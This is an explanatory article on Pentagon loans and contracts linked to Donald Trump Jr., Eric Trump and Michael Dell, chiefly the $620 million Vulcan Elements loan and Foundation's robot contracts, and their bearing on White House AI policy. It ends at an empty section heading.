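# Pentagon deals of Trump's sons and allies, and their link to White House AI policy

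## The September 2026 reports and how the president's sons hold their stakes

Since Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, several companies linked to his two eldest sons, Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump, have received loans and contracts from the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War). Dell Technologies, the computer maker run by the president's ally Michael Dell, has won a far larger contract. Over the same period, the administration has favored voluntary agreements with artificial intelligence (AI) companies over binding rules. Critics suspect a connection, because many of the family's investments gain value when spending on AI and defense rises. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

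On 14 September 2026 the president dismissed calls for guardrails on AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Pushes Back on AI Safeguards as Family Investments Grow* (2026), he believes a "strong president" is all the country needs. Some of his staff appeared less sure. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) described senior officials who had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails. The Washington Post published its report on the family's AI investments on 20 September, and the Guardian had published one by the next day.

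### What the two newspapers reported

Much of the Post's reporting concerned the president's own money. The president has disclosed about 30,000 stock trades since his return to office, according to an account of the reporting in the Korean newspaper Herald Economy, *AI 속도조절은 ‘안돼’라더니…트럼프 父子, 반도체·데이터센터에 거액 베팅* (2026). That figure covers all disclosed trades, not just those related to AI, but many were in companies that supply the AI build-out, such as Dell, the memory-chip maker Micron and the power-equipment maker GE Vernova. More recently, his accounts bought shares in companies whose stock prices had fallen as calls to slow AI development spread, including the chipmaker Broadcom and the server maker Supermicro.

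The Post also reported that Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, a Florida investment firm founded in 2023 that has raised a $1.2 billion fund for data centers and similar property. Trump Media, the parent company of the president's social network, has merged with a developer of nuclear power plants, and data centers need a great deal of electricity.

Recent presidents put their assets in a blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages the money without telling the owner how it is invested. *Trump’s AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Post as saying that Trump "has not placed his assets in a blind trust". His assets are in a trust whose trustee is Trump Jr. The White House replied that a fully independent manager handles the president's investments and that neither he nor his relatives can influence what the manager buys or when. If true, that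 is a good answer to the worry about the stock trades, but it does not address the sons' own ventures, which they choose for themselves.

The Guardian's report focused more on the Pentagon. 吳 (2026), in *川普政府加速AI布局 家族投資與政府合約引發利益衝突討論*, summarized both newspapers' reports for Taiwanese readers: the sons had taken part in a string of AI and defense investments, including Vulcan Elements and some robot and drone startups, and several of these companies later obtained Pentagon loans or contracts. 吳 adds that the questions so far are political and ethical, and that nobody has found the companies or the family to have broken the law.

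The reports contain two different stories. The president sets AI policy while his portfolio rises and falls with AI stocks, and the military buys from and lends to companies in which his sons have an interest. AI rules directly affect the president's portfolio, but they bear on the military's deals only as far as the companies involved depend on AI, and most depend on it less than the headlines suggest.

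### The four deals

| Company and product | Family member or ally | Agency | Amount | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Elements, rare-earth magnets | Donald Trump Jr., through 1789 Capital | Pentagon, Office of Strategic Capital | $620 million | Announced November 2025 | Loan |
| Foundation Future Industries, robots | Eric Trump, adviser | Marine Corps | About $24 million | Before June 2026 | Contract |
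| Powerus, interceptor drones | Both sons | Air Force | No figure reported | By 1 May 2026 | Purchase |
| Dell Technologies, Microsoft licences | Michael Dell, ally | Pentagon | $9.7 billion | 27 May 2026 | Contract |

The evidence for these rows is uneven. The Vulcan loan is well documented. The sum for Foundation comes from The Standing's *Pentagon awards Dell ~$9.7B software contract weeks after Trump bought Dell stock* (2026), an entry in an anonymous online archive. The entry gives the sum as a Pentagon figure and does not name the Marine Corps. The evidence for the Air Force order is even weaker. It comes from Epitome of Hatred, an anonymous blog hostile to the family, which cites a Bloomberg report of a "limited procurement order" for a Powerus interceptor called the Guardian-2.

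Of the four products, magnets have the least to do with AI. Vulcan's go into drones, radars and other military equipment, and the case for the loan rests on China's control of rare earths. Robots have the most to do with AI, since a robot needs it to do useful work without a human at the controls. Interceptor drones fall in between. They can use AI to follow a target, but Condon's (2026) Associated Press report on Powerus, *Trump sons to Gulf states*, never mentions AI in describing the company or its sales pitch. Dell's shares count as an AI investment because it sells servers to AI data centers. But The Next Web describes its Pentagon contract as a consolidation of Microsoft licences across the military, and those licences are for ordinary office software.

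Later deals have been much larger than the sons' three. In October the president announced a $6.6 billion investment with an AI defense company, and ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) described the resulting contract, for a plant in Baltimore, as the latest with links to the brothers. On 30 November, *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan* (Faturechi and Davis, 2026) reported that the Pentagon might lend up to $15 billion to Hadrian Automation, which wants to build factories for defense production. 1789 Capital had recently made a major investment in Hadrian. The Pentagon had not approved the loan by then.

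### Loans, contracts and conflicts

These deals give companies money on very different terms. Under a contract, the government pays a company for goods or work, and the simplest example is a single order for drones. Large contracts usually have a ceiling, the most the government may spend over the contract's life, and actual spending can fall well short of it. Dell may therefore never receive the full $9.7 billion reported in headlines, and much of what it does receive will presumably go to Microsoft.

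The borrower has to repay a government loan with interest, but benefits from a larger loan or a lower interest rate than private lenders would offer a young company. Government lenders often start with a conditional commitment, which means they announce the loan but pay it out only if the borrower meets set conditions. The payment can come months after the announcement, and sometimes it never comes. The announcement can still change the company's value, because investors price in what they expect.

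The Pentagon's loan to Vulcan was part of a $1.4 billion deal that also involved a second company, ReElement Technologies, according to Popular Information's *Trump Jr.-backed startup receives $620 million Pentagon loan*. The Commerce Department put in $50 million in return for $50 million of Vulcan's shares, and private investors put in $550 million. The Pentagon gets warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Taxpayers therefore share in any rise in Vulcan's value, and the Pentagon can leave the warrants unused if the value falls. But the Pentagon and 1789 Capital both benefit when Vulcan's shares rise, which is slightly awkward for a department that may also become Vulcan's customer.

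People in this dispute often conflate conflicts of interest, favoritism and crime. An official has a conflict of interest when a private interest could affect a public decision, whether or not it does. Favoritism means that someone actually got better treatment because of who they knew. A crime requires breaking a particular law, and much of what most people would call favoritism breaks none.

A president who owns shares in companies his policies affect has a conflict of interest in the everyday sense. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that a sitting president can legally hold stocks, and that many have done so. Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told the magazine only that it was "an unusual position for a president to be in".

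Kedric Payne, general counsel of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, was also careful about the Vulcan loan. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that "we do not know for certain if, or how" the president influenced it, though he said presidents should avoid even the appearance of using their office to enrich their family. Payne spoke soon after the deal became public. In May 2026, ProPublica's *The White House Intervened to Get a $620 Million Deal* (Faturechi, 2026) reported that the request for the loan had come directly from the White House. This is evidence about what the White House did, so the suspicion of favoritism is much stronger for Vulcan than for the other three deals.

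### How the sons hold their stakes

The sons have expanded their business a great deal since 2025. According to Condon, they say this is because they got no credit for holding back during their father's first term and have decided not to hold back much this time. They hold their interests in several ways, and a federal award benefits them differently in each.

1789 Capital is a venture capital firm, which means it raises money from outside investors, buys shares in private companies, and hopes to sell them years later for much more. Its partners get a share of the profit. According to Faturechi, the firm invested in Vulcan about three months before the Pentagon announced its loan, and the size of the stake is undisclosed. The firm told ProPublica that it played no role in the loan and did not learn of it before the public did.

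The longest list of 1789 Capital's holdings comes from an advocacy group, Democracy Defenders Fund. Its *The Family Legacy* (2026) lists Vulcan, Hadrian, the weapons maker Anduril, the rocket company Firehawk Aerospace, the gun retailer GrabAGun and a group of prediction markets. Democracy Defenders Fund campaigns against the conduct it is cataloguing, so the list is more useful as a source of leads than as proof. ProPublica has independently established the investments in Vulcan and Hadrian. Condon also mentions prediction markets and federal contractors making rocket parts among the brothers' interests, but doesn't name companies. The Pentagon deals are one part of a large and mixed collection of businesses that extends well beyond defense.

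Advisory roles are simpler. A company gives a well-known person a title and some shares, and the adviser gains if the share price rises, without having invested any money. Trump Jr. became an adviser to Unusual Machines, a drone company, weeks after his father won the 2024 election, although he had, in words that Truthout quoted, "no notable experience with drones or military contracting". According to *The defence makes the Trumps rich* (2026), the Italian newspaper Il Foglio's summary of an earlier Post analysis, the company's chief executive, Allan Evans, said that Trump Jr.'s involvement had raised its profile and share price. Evans also says that Trump Jr. played no role in securing its government contracts. Both statements can be true, because investors may pay more for a company if they expect his name to help with the Pentagon, whether or not it does.

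Eric Trump advises the robot company Foundation Future Industries. Being an adviser does not mean he owns shares, and the value of the Marine Corps contract to him depends on whether he does.

The brothers' stake in Dominari Holdings is the most complicated of these arrangements. Dominari is a small financial group with offices in Trump Tower that makes money partly by helping little-known companies sell shares to the public. Benzinga's *Trump Sons Back $1 Billion Investment Network* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, cites filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, showing that the brothers together own roughly 12% of Dominari and that Dominari owns 90% of its investment arm, American Ventures. Both brothers have also put their own money into investment vehicles that Dominari runs, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Sons’ New Bid to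 Cash In on Daddy’s Presidency Exposed*, which draws on the same Financial Times report. The network has steered about $1 billion into smaller public companies in industries that the administration is promoting.

Money also moves between the companies in this circle. Dominari took Unusual Machines public in early 2024, and Trump Jr. became an adviser to Unusual Machines later that year. In 2026 Unusual Machines invested $30 million in Powerus, a company founded by veterans of US special operations forces in which American Ventures also has a stake. Powerus then announced a deal to bring in both brothers, which Condon says could give them sizable stakes. It plans to go public through a reverse merger, in which a private company combines with one that is already publicly traded and so skips much of the usual paperwork. Its merger partner is a Trump-linked, Nasdaq-listed company that owns a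 few golf courses in Florida.

None of this is unlawful on its face, and small companies with friends in common often invest in each other. But it means that a single Air Force order could benefit the brothers through their own shares in Powerus, through American Ventures, and through Unusual Machines. Powerus denied that the arrangement created any conflict. Eric Trump told the Associated Press that he was "incredibly proud to invest in companies I believe in", and that drones are the wave of the future.

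Some of the brothers' other interests are much closer to AI than anything in the table. Proof News used securities filings to tie both brothers to XTEND, which makes AI-powered drones. Robert Reich, a former labor secretary and a persistent critic of the president, argued in Truthdig's *Why Does Trump Love AI?* (2026) that the explanation for Trump's enthusiasm starts with his sons' investments in American Data Centers, a cloud computing and AI infrastructure firm. The New York Times reported on 30 November, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Family’s Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (2026), that the sons are officers at firms that have invested alongside the AI chipmaker Nvidia in several technology companies, and that the president himself holds millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. Vulcan would want its magnet factory under any AI policy, so if light AI regulation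 pays the family, it probably does so mainly through these other interests and the president's portfolio.

### From a federal award to a partner's income

A Pentagon loan goes to the borrower, not to its shareholders, but it can still make the shareholders a lot richer. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a startup wants to build a factory, and investors think it has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the money. The company would be worth $1 billion to its shareholders after debts if it built the factory, and nothing otherwise. On those odds the company is worth $100 million today, and a venture fund buys 10% of it for $10 million.

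Three months later the government announces a large loan. Investors now put the chance of a working factory at 1 in 2, so the company is worth $500 million and the fund's 10% stake is worth $50 million. The startup has not yet received any of the loan or sold any magnets.

If the fund can sell at that price, it makes a $40 million profit. Venture fund managers typically keep about 20% of the fund's profits, a share called carried interest. Here the managers would keep $8 million, and the outside investors would get $42 million, made up of their original $10 million and $32 million of profit. A partner entitled to a quarter of the carried interest would receive $2 million. If the startup had given an adviser 1% of its shares, those shares would have risen in value from $1 million to $5 million.

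In practice, the gain exists only on paper until the fund sells, which may take years, and the startup may fail in the meantime. Managers usually earn carried interest on the results of a whole fund, so losses on other investments can wipe it out. They also charge an annual fee, often around 2% of the money they manage, regardless of how the investments perform. A firm whose companies have won a string of federal awards will find it easier to raise its next fund, and its fees grow with the size of that fund.

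An interest held through Dominari is more diluted. Suppose American Ventures had managed the imaginary fund and earned the $8 million. Dominari's 90% would be $7.2 million, and the brothers' 12% of that would be about $860,000, before costs and taxes. Any benefit to them would come through a rise in the value of their Dominari shares. Any money they had invested in the fund would earn a separate return.

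In this example, a fund that buys after the announcement pays the higher price and gains nothing from the loan, which is why reporters have focused on the three months between 1789 Capital's investment and the Vulcan announcement. The interval does not prove much by itself, though. Venture firms try to buy into companies that are about to win large deals, and a firm with no political connections might have made the same bet because of the government's alarm over Chinese magnets. The partner's $2 million profit is evidence of a conflict of interest but almost no evidence of favoritism, because he would make the same amount whether he lobbied for the loan, knew about it in advance, or read about it in the newspaper.

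Only some of this can be checked, because disclosure rules depend on who owns a holding and what kind it is. The president must disclose his trades, which is how the Post counted 30,000 of them. His adult sons hold no public office and file no such reports. Publicly traded companies must identify their large shareholders, so the brothers' share of Dominari is public. Private companies and venture funds do not have to. Repeating the calculation for Vulcan would require the size of 1789 Capital's stake, which is undisclosed, as well as the price it paid and Trump Jr.'s share of the carried interest, which venture firms do not ordinarily publish.

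## The $620 million Pentagon loan to Vulcan Elements

Vulcan Elements, a startup in North Carolina, makes permanent magnets from neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is a rare earth, one of a group of metals that are fairly easy to find but hard to separate from the minerals that contain them. Neodymium magnets are very strong for their weight, which matters in anything that flies. In a small drone's motor, the magnets sit on the part that spins, and electronics switch the current through a ring of fixed coils so that the coils keep pulling the magnets around. Fighter jets, submarines, satellites and electric cars also contain neodymium magnets. Some machines that make computer chips do too, which is why Vulcan qualified for money from a semiconductor program, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces CHIPS Incentives Letter of Intent with Vulcan Elements*. In the same announcement,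 an official named AI data centers among the industries that would benefit, which is about the closest connection between the loan and AI.

A student at Harvard Business School started Vulcan in 2023. By the time it opened its first factory in March 2025, it had raised less than $10 million and won some small defense contracts, the first under President Biden. When the loan became public, Popular Information put Vulcan's staff at around 30, which works out to more than $20 million per employee. Faturechi put it at fewer than 50. A letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) says eight, citing a federal small-business database, but that entry is probably old.

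The loan responds to a bipartisan concern that predates this administration. China dominates the separation of rare earths, and nearly every advanced military depends on its supply chain. Faturechi gives the example of samarium, a rare earth in the magnets that help guide Tomahawk missiles. As of 2025, China produced the entire world supply. Vulcan's factory would not fix that problem, because the loan would pay for neodymium magnets, which do not contain samarium. But after China restricted exports of several rare earths in 2025, few people in Washington needed persuading that the Pentagon should have another supplier.

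### How the Office of Strategic Capital lends

The Office of Strategic Capital (OSC), the Pentagon's lending arm, gives young manufacturers an alternative to selling a large stake to venture investors. According to *As Audits and Investigations Loom, the Pentagon Negotiates a $15B Loan* (Dewey, 2026), Congress authorized the office to make loans, guarantee other lenders' loans and give technical help to companies that matter to defense supply. It barred loans to companies whose products have only military uses. Magnets that are also used in electric cars easily meet this requirement. A borrower with civilian customers can also keep repaying its loan when Pentagon orders run short.

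The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025, provides the authority for Vulcan's loan. The law allows OSC to lend up to $100 billion for critical minerals and related industries, according to the Department of War's *Office of Strategic Capital Agrees to Joint $700M Conditional Loan Commitment*. Faturechi puts the office's total lending authority at $200 billion, up from about $1 billion under Biden.

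Under Biden, companies applied through an open process and staff vetted each one methodically. People involved admitted to Faturechi that this was slow. The Trump administration put former Wall Street executives in charge, and they seek out companies and rely more on people they know. "We're not going to wait for people to apply to us," a former OSC official told him. But the office still invited proposals for a new critical minerals program in August 2026, Newsroom America reported.

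Once the office is interested in a company, its staff review the company's finances, technology and legal position. If they are satisfied, the office announces a conditional commitment. More checks follow before "financial close", when the loan becomes final, although news reports tend to treat the conditional commitment as the end of the review.

The Pentagon's warrants offset some of the risk of lending to a startup. But the department's announcement does not include the number of shares they cover or the price, so outsiders cannot tell how much the warrants are worth.

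Congress does not have to set aside $620 million for the government to lend $620 million. Under federal budget rules dating from 1990, it has to cover only what the loan will probably cost the government over its life. The main part of that cost is the expected loss:

expected loss = amount lent × chance of default × share of the money lost in a default

As a hypothetical example, suppose the borrower has a 20% chance of defaulting, in which case the government would recover 40% of its money by selling the factory and lose the other 60%. The expected loss would be $620 million × 0.20 × 0.60, or $74.4 million, which is 12% of the loan. If the borrower also paid more interest than the government pays on its own debt, and the difference were worth 4% of the loan, the cost would fall to 8%. An appropriation of about $50 million would then support the whole $620 million.

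At that rate, $500 million from Congress would support $6.25 billion of loans. For the same $500 million to support $100 billion, the loans' expected cost would have to be 0.5%. That might be reasonable for large, profitable companies, but it is hard to believe for startups building their first big factory. The $100 billion is a legal ceiling, and the office could reach it with borrowers like Vulcan only if Congress appropriated much more or somebody made very optimistic estimates of the loans' cost.

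The government makes those estimates itself. If losses turn out higher, the Treasury covers the difference without another vote in Congress. The staff's review is therefore most of the protection taxpayers have, and rushing it could cost them money even if nobody had an improper motive.

### The $1.4 billion package

Vulcan's loan was the largest part of a package for Vulcan and ReElement Technologies of Indiana. ReElement planned to extract purified rare-earth oxides from electronic waste and old magnets, and Vulcan would make new magnets from the oxides. Together, the companies expected to produce up to 10,000 metric tons of magnet material within several years.

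| Part of the package | Amount | What the government gets | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSC loan to Vulcan | $620 million | Repayment with interest, and warrants | No report of closing or payment |
| OSC loan to ReElement | $80 million | Repayment with interest, and warrants | ReElement gave it up by July 2026 |
| Commerce Department money for Vulcan's equipment | $50 million | $50 million of Vulcan shares | $35 million paid in September 2026 |
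| Private investment | $550 million | Nothing | No public breakdown |

These parts add up to $1.3 billion, $100 million less than the $1.4 billion that Popular Information and others reported. The gap is probably private money for ReElement, though this is a guess. Hoodline (2026) describes OSC's loans as "matched by private capital", and if investors matched ReElement's $80 million, the total would be $1.38 billion, which rounds to $1.4 billion.

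Some accounts list a $50 million Commerce grant and others a $50 million Commerce equity stake, but both refer to the same $50 million. In November 2025 Commerce had signed only a non-binding letter of intent, and neither it nor the Pentagon had promised Vulcan money without conditions.

### How the request reached the Pentagon

In August 2025 Vulcan announced that it had raised $65 million in a round led by Altimeter Capital. 1789 Capital, Trump Jr.'s firm, also invested, but its stake is still undisclosed. Bloomberg estimated Vulcan's value at about $200 million around that time, so the round bought about a third of the company. The lead investor usually puts in the most, which would leave 1789 Capital with less than half of that third, or at most about 16% of the company.

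OSC staff learned around September or October that the White House wanted a loan for Vulcan. On 28 October, Trump Jr. hosted Peter Navarro, the president's senior counselor for trade and manufacturing, on his streaming show. On 3 November, less than three months after the funding round, the Commerce Department announced its part of the package and mentioned the Pentagon's loan. The public first learned of the White House request on 28 May 2026, when Faturechi reported in ProPublica that it had come from Navarro.

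Faturechi based that finding on interviews and Defense Department records. He does not quote the records, so readers cannot judge how explicit they are. Much of the rest of his reporting depends on anonymous officials. One told him that the Pentagon was considering dozens of companies at the time, and that Vulcan's was the only deal a top presidential aide had initiated. Another, who worked on the loan, recalled the message as "The call came from the White House: We have to get this done."

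Faturechi could not establish how Navarro delivered the request, or whether he presented it as an order or a recommendation. The difference matters because a trade adviser's job includes recommending that the Pentagon look at a promising magnet company, but ordering it to lend $620 million to a particular company would be making a decision that belongs to the lending office.

Navarro first called the story "fake news on steroids", ProPublica reported in its follow-up. In July 2026, however, he told Reuters that he had advocated for the Vulcan and ReElement financing, citing the need for American supply chains, according to Scheyder and Renshaw. Advocating for a deal is less than initiating it, so his statement does not confirm everything in the ProPublica account, but the evidence that he supported the financing no longer depends on anonymous sources.

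Staff normally vet a company for many months. According to the official who worked on the loan, they finished this one in weeks, working late nights with little sleep. Rushing a conditional commitment is less reckless than rushing a final loan, because more checks come before any payment. After ReElement's loan was announced, for example, Pentagon reviewers came to doubt the company's revenue projections and its ability to refine at scale. Shangbao (2026) reported that Navarro attacked the "due diligence cops" in the Pentagon, and that the office had not yet paid ReElement anything. By July ReElement had dropped the loan. Officials told Reuters that the company had struggled to satisfy the review, while its chief executive said it had decided it did not need the money.

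The later checks did stop a doubtful loan from going out, but the government had already helped ReElement by announcing it. The State Department boasted in February that the deal had "crowded in" another $200 million of private funding for the company, according to *Pentagon doubts over rare earths deal provoke White House clash*. Three days after ReElement withdrew, it received $25 million of federal investment from another source, as House Natural Resources Committee Democrats pointed out.

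Vulcan benefited in the same way. Estimates of its value rose from about $200 million to about $2 billion after the announcement. Schiff and two fellow senators wrote that this increased the value of Trump Jr.'s investment by as much as 90 percent. That looks like a slip, since a tenfold rise is 900 percent. The early investors probably gained less, because a company's valuation normally includes the cash new investors put in. If the $550 million of private money bought new shares, the existing shares would be worth about $1.45 billion, roughly seven times the earlier figure, which is still an extraordinary paper gain for a few months.

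Other companies had a harder time. Brodie Sutherland, who runs the Nevada tungsten mining company Patriot Critical Minerals, told Faturechi that his firm had hired a lobbyist. The lobbyist found someone with a connection to OSC, and that person introduced the company to a staff member. Sutherland was optimistic, saying, "We're hopeful you don't need to be chums with Trump Jr." Pentagon records that Faturechi reviewed show that the office had already considered his company for a loan and rejected it, without stating why.

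The call from the White House sets Vulcan's loan apart from OSC's other large deals. The rejection of one tungsten miner does not show that Vulcan was chosen ahead of better applicants, which would require a comparison with other magnet makers that wanted the money. The loan's size is weak evidence too. It was OSC's largest when announced and made up about a seventh of the $4.5 billion the office had committed by January 2026, but the office has since made conditional commitments of $820 million to the drone maker Performance Drone Works and $1.5 billion to the chip-materials company Wolfspeed. Dewey also lists a $500 million deal with Phoenix Tailings, another rare-earth company.

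### The denials and the strategic case

Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said that Trump Jr. does not discuss companies he has invested in with federal officials, did not speak to Navarro about Vulcan, and "has no knowledge about how this deal came together". Vulcan's chief executive, John Maslin, said in 2025 that Trump Jr. had played no role. In September 2026 the company told Axios that it "did not ask or solicit its investors to facilitate the Pentagon loan" (Demarest, 2026, *Vulcan supplying rare-earth magnets for Army drone push*).

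All of this and Faturechi's account could both be true, because Navarro could have known that his friend's firm had invested in Vulcan and acted without anyone asking him to. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, made this point about Vulcan's federal money in December: "People don't want to upset the president's kids."

The Pentagon's denial is harder to reconcile with the evidence. A spokesperson told ProPublica that "No company receives preferential treatment" and that political connections play "absolutely no role" in its funding decisions. A loan that staff hurried through because the White House wanted it looks like preferential treatment in the ordinary sense, whatever the reason. The Pentagon did not quite deny the hurry, saying that officials balance "lightning speed with rigorous diligence". The White House said that Navarro and the Pentagon were working together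 to secure mineral supplies "at Trump Speed", which is close to an admission that he was involved.

So the argument is mostly about his motive. The two men are close. Trump Jr. visited Navarro in prison while Navarro was serving a sentence for defying a congressional subpoena, and Navarro later named him in the dedication of a book. On the October show, Trump Jr. urged his nearly two million subscribers to buy it. They also discussed rare earths, but not Vulcan.

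But Navarro has long warned about China's hold on rare earths, and might well have pushed for an American magnet maker even if Trump Jr. had no connection to Vulcan. He also publicly defended ReElement's loan, though this is weaker evidence of a strategic motive because ReElement was Vulcan's intended supplier.

The strategic case for the loan is good. The United States needs magnets that do not depend on China, and private investors had been slow to pay for the factories. The Pentagon had already made a large deal for the same purpose with a more established company, MP Materials, but relying on one American supplier would be only a partial improvement on relying on China. Vulcan had also been winning defense contracts since before Trump returned to office. Demarest reported in September that it had won its tenth, to supply magnets for SkyFoundry, the Army's plan to mass-produce small drones.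 Maslin said Vulcan won because it was "decoupled" from China.

All this supports a loan to some American magnet maker. It is less clear why the Pentagon chose Vulcan, why it did so within weeks, and why the loan was about three times what the company was worth that summer. ReElement's departure has also weakened the case a little, because ReElement was to supply separated rare-earth oxides, and separation is the step that China controls most tightly. People familiar with the matter said that Vulcan's loan could go ahead without ReElement's, but it is unclear whether Vulcan will need another source of oxides.

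### What lawmakers asked

In January 2026, Democratic senators first asked the Pentagon to explain the award. The Pentagon replied only about conflicts of interest from its own employees' financial holdings and did not explain how it had chosen Vulcan. It may have no procedure for checking whether an award would benefit the president's family, in which case its staff could follow every rule without checking this.

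After the ProPublica report, five Democrats sent a letter to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published. Their most important questions were whether Navarro acted at someone else's direction, what reasons he gave the Pentagon, whether anyone at the White House reviewed the ethics first, and whether the president knew. Navarro's reasons could be especially informative, because a memo comparing Vulcan with its competitors would support the administration's version, while an instruction to lend with no justification would support the critics'.

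In July, Schiff and two other senators asked OSC's director, David Lorch, for the exact terms of the loan and a list of the office's staff whom Trump Jr. had interviewed or recommended for their jobs. Trump Jr. has acknowledged helping to screen candidates for senior Pentagon posts after the 2024 election, so he could have influenced the office through its staff without mentioning Vulcan. The senators offered no evidence that anyone who worked on the loan had gotten their job with his help.

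House Democrats questioned Vulcan. Maslin had met committee staff on 16 April 2026 and assured them that Vulcan had not benefited from political favoritism. In an August letter, House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (2026) told him that the ProPublica report contradicted this. The report undermines his assurance, but he may have believed it, since nobody has shown that he knew about Navarro's request. Vulcan answered the committees on 22 September.

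Because the Democrats were in the minority in both chambers, they could not compel anyone to answer. House Republicans had voted down a subpoena for Trump Jr. in March, according to Public Trust Tracker's *$620M Pentagon loan to Vulcan Elements* (2026), and requests to the Pentagon's inspector general followed.

### What the government has paid so far

By 4 December 2026, thirteen months after the announcement, there was still no public report that the loan had closed. Officials told Reuters in July that it was going ahead as planned, according to 观察者网's *被寄予“抗华”厚望的美国稀土公司，放弃五角大楼贷款* (2026). Follow the Grift's *Pentagon loan commitment to Vulcan Elements* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks money reaching the president's circle, notes that nobody has reported any payment. The people who run the site would have every reason to list one. A private company can close a loan quietly, so the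 lack of reports does not prove that the loan has not closed, but it is misleading to write, as several lawmakers have, that Vulcan "received" $620 million.

Vulcan is building a 1.1-million-square-foot factory in Benson, North Carolina, and says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on equipment and infrastructure. If the Pentagon has paid nothing, most of that money must be private. A skeptic could conclude that Vulcan never needed the loan, while the administration could reply that investors put up the money only because the Pentagon had promised to lend. Both may be partly right.

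In September 2026, the Commerce Department paid Vulcan the full $35 million first installment of its $50 million award, according to *A Donald Trump Jr.-Linked Company Didn’t Meet Requirements for Government Money* (Faturechi, 2026). Vulcan was required to spend $50 million on specific equipment before that payment but had spent about $42 million, and Commerce waived the requirement. An official familiar with many other awards under the same program told Faturechi that this was "one of a kind" and that some staff feared Vulcan was getting special treatment again.

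Vulcan says it found more efficient equipment at a lower price, and so met its commitments under budget and with twice the planned capacity. If so, the target was partly at fault, because it would penalize a company for saving money. But a cheaper factory needs less public money, and the official asked why the government should pay the full amount for it. A payment proportional to Vulcan's spending would have been about $29 million, so the waiver was worth roughly $6 million to the company.

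Diane Sidebottom, a former federal official who specializes in this type of contract, said agencies usually reserve such waivers for emergencies, such as a cash shortage or a supply delay outside the company's control. The documents Faturechi reviewed mention neither. Commerce said it was following the contract strictly and did not respond when he asked it to elaborate. A lawyer for 1789 Capital said neither the firm nor Trump Jr. knew about the waiver or asked for it. Faturechi reports no White House involvement this time, so the evidence of favoritism is weaker for the $35 million Vulcan has received than for the $620 million it may still be waiting for.

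## The Marine Corps robot contract and the Air Force drone purchases

The sons' robot and drone companies have received far less from the Pentagon than it promised Vulcan, and nobody has reported a call from the White House on behalf of any of them. Foundation Future Industries makes humanoid robots, Powerus makes drones, and Unusual Machines makes drone parts. AI matters a great deal to the robots, somewhat to the drones and hardly at all to the parts. All three companies may gain more from federal limits on their foreign competitors than from their military sales so far.

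### Foundation's humanoid robot

Foundation, a San Francisco startup, makes a two-legged robot called the Phantom. The current version, the MK-1, is 180 cm tall, weighs 80 kg and walks at about 6 km/h, according to *特朗普之子入局机器人赛道，联手AMD造人形机器人* (刘, 2026). The company wants the military to use Phantoms to carry supplies, scout ahead and eventually breach enemy positions. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, says the government would pay $300,000 for each robot.

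A factory robot can repeat one programmed movement, but a robot in an unfamiliar building needs AI to interpret what its sensors detect and decide what to do. Developers train this AI on large amounts of data about handling objects. A reporter who visited Foundation saw the Phantom handling colored children's blocks to produce this data, according to a BBC article that Hiru News republished.

The robot is far from ready for breaching. The MK-1 can carry only about 44 pounds, is not waterproof and lacks the battery life for long deployments, according to eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions*. Foundation says the next model, the MK-2, will carry twice as much.

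### Where the $24 million comes from

In April 2026 Eric Trump appeared on television with Pathak to promote what Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* described as a single, recently won contract. But The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* refers to several research contracts, and eWeek attributes them to the Army, Navy and Air Force.

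The Marine Corps does not appear in either list. It seems to be involved as a future tester, because Robotics Press' *$24M for a Humanoid Robot With No Public Reliability Data* mentions breaching trials the Marines were planning. The Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy, so a Navy research contract could pay for those trials. That may be why later reports called the whole sum a "Marine Corps contract".

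Much of the money also predated April. On 26 February, eWeek's *San Francisco Startup Pitches Armed Humanoid Robots to Trump Administration* (2026) reported that NBC Bay Area had found at least $18 million of military contracts in federal data, so at most $6 million was added in the following weeks. Foundation says Eric Trump has been an investor and its chief strategy adviser since early 2026. Research contracts usually take months to arrange, so some of the $18 million probably predates his involvement.

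It is unclear whether Foundation has $24 million of contracts. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reported that federal spending records contain no such contract with the company. Its subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics, has four contracts totaling $3.22 million. But a year before the Fox interview, Boardwalk's research partner IHMC, a robotics institute in Florida, won an award of about $24 million. If Foundation was counting that award as its own, the $24 million figure dates from well before Eric Trump joined.

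Focal News is a small local site, and its total is hard to reconcile with NBC's $18 million unless NBC also counted work that belonged to partners. But the $24 million figure has little independent support. When ABC News added up the sons' deals in October, it took many of its figures from the government's contracting database, but for Foundation's $24 million it cited only what Eric Trump and Pathak had said on television. Pathak did not respond to ABC's questions.

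The procedure under Foundation's contracts may matter more than their dollar amount. According to The Deep Dive's *Corruption In Plain Sight*, they include a Phase III pathway under the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which federal agencies pay small companies to develop technology. Companies compete for Phase I, which pays for a feasibility study, and Phase II, which pays for a prototype. In Phase III, an agency can buy the resulting product without another competition, and the program sets no limit on the size of the order. A military service could therefore order a thousand Phantoms directly from Foundation. This is a sensible way to stop small companies from losing their inventions to large contractors, but it also means that rivals might not get to bid on a big order.

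### What the robots have done since

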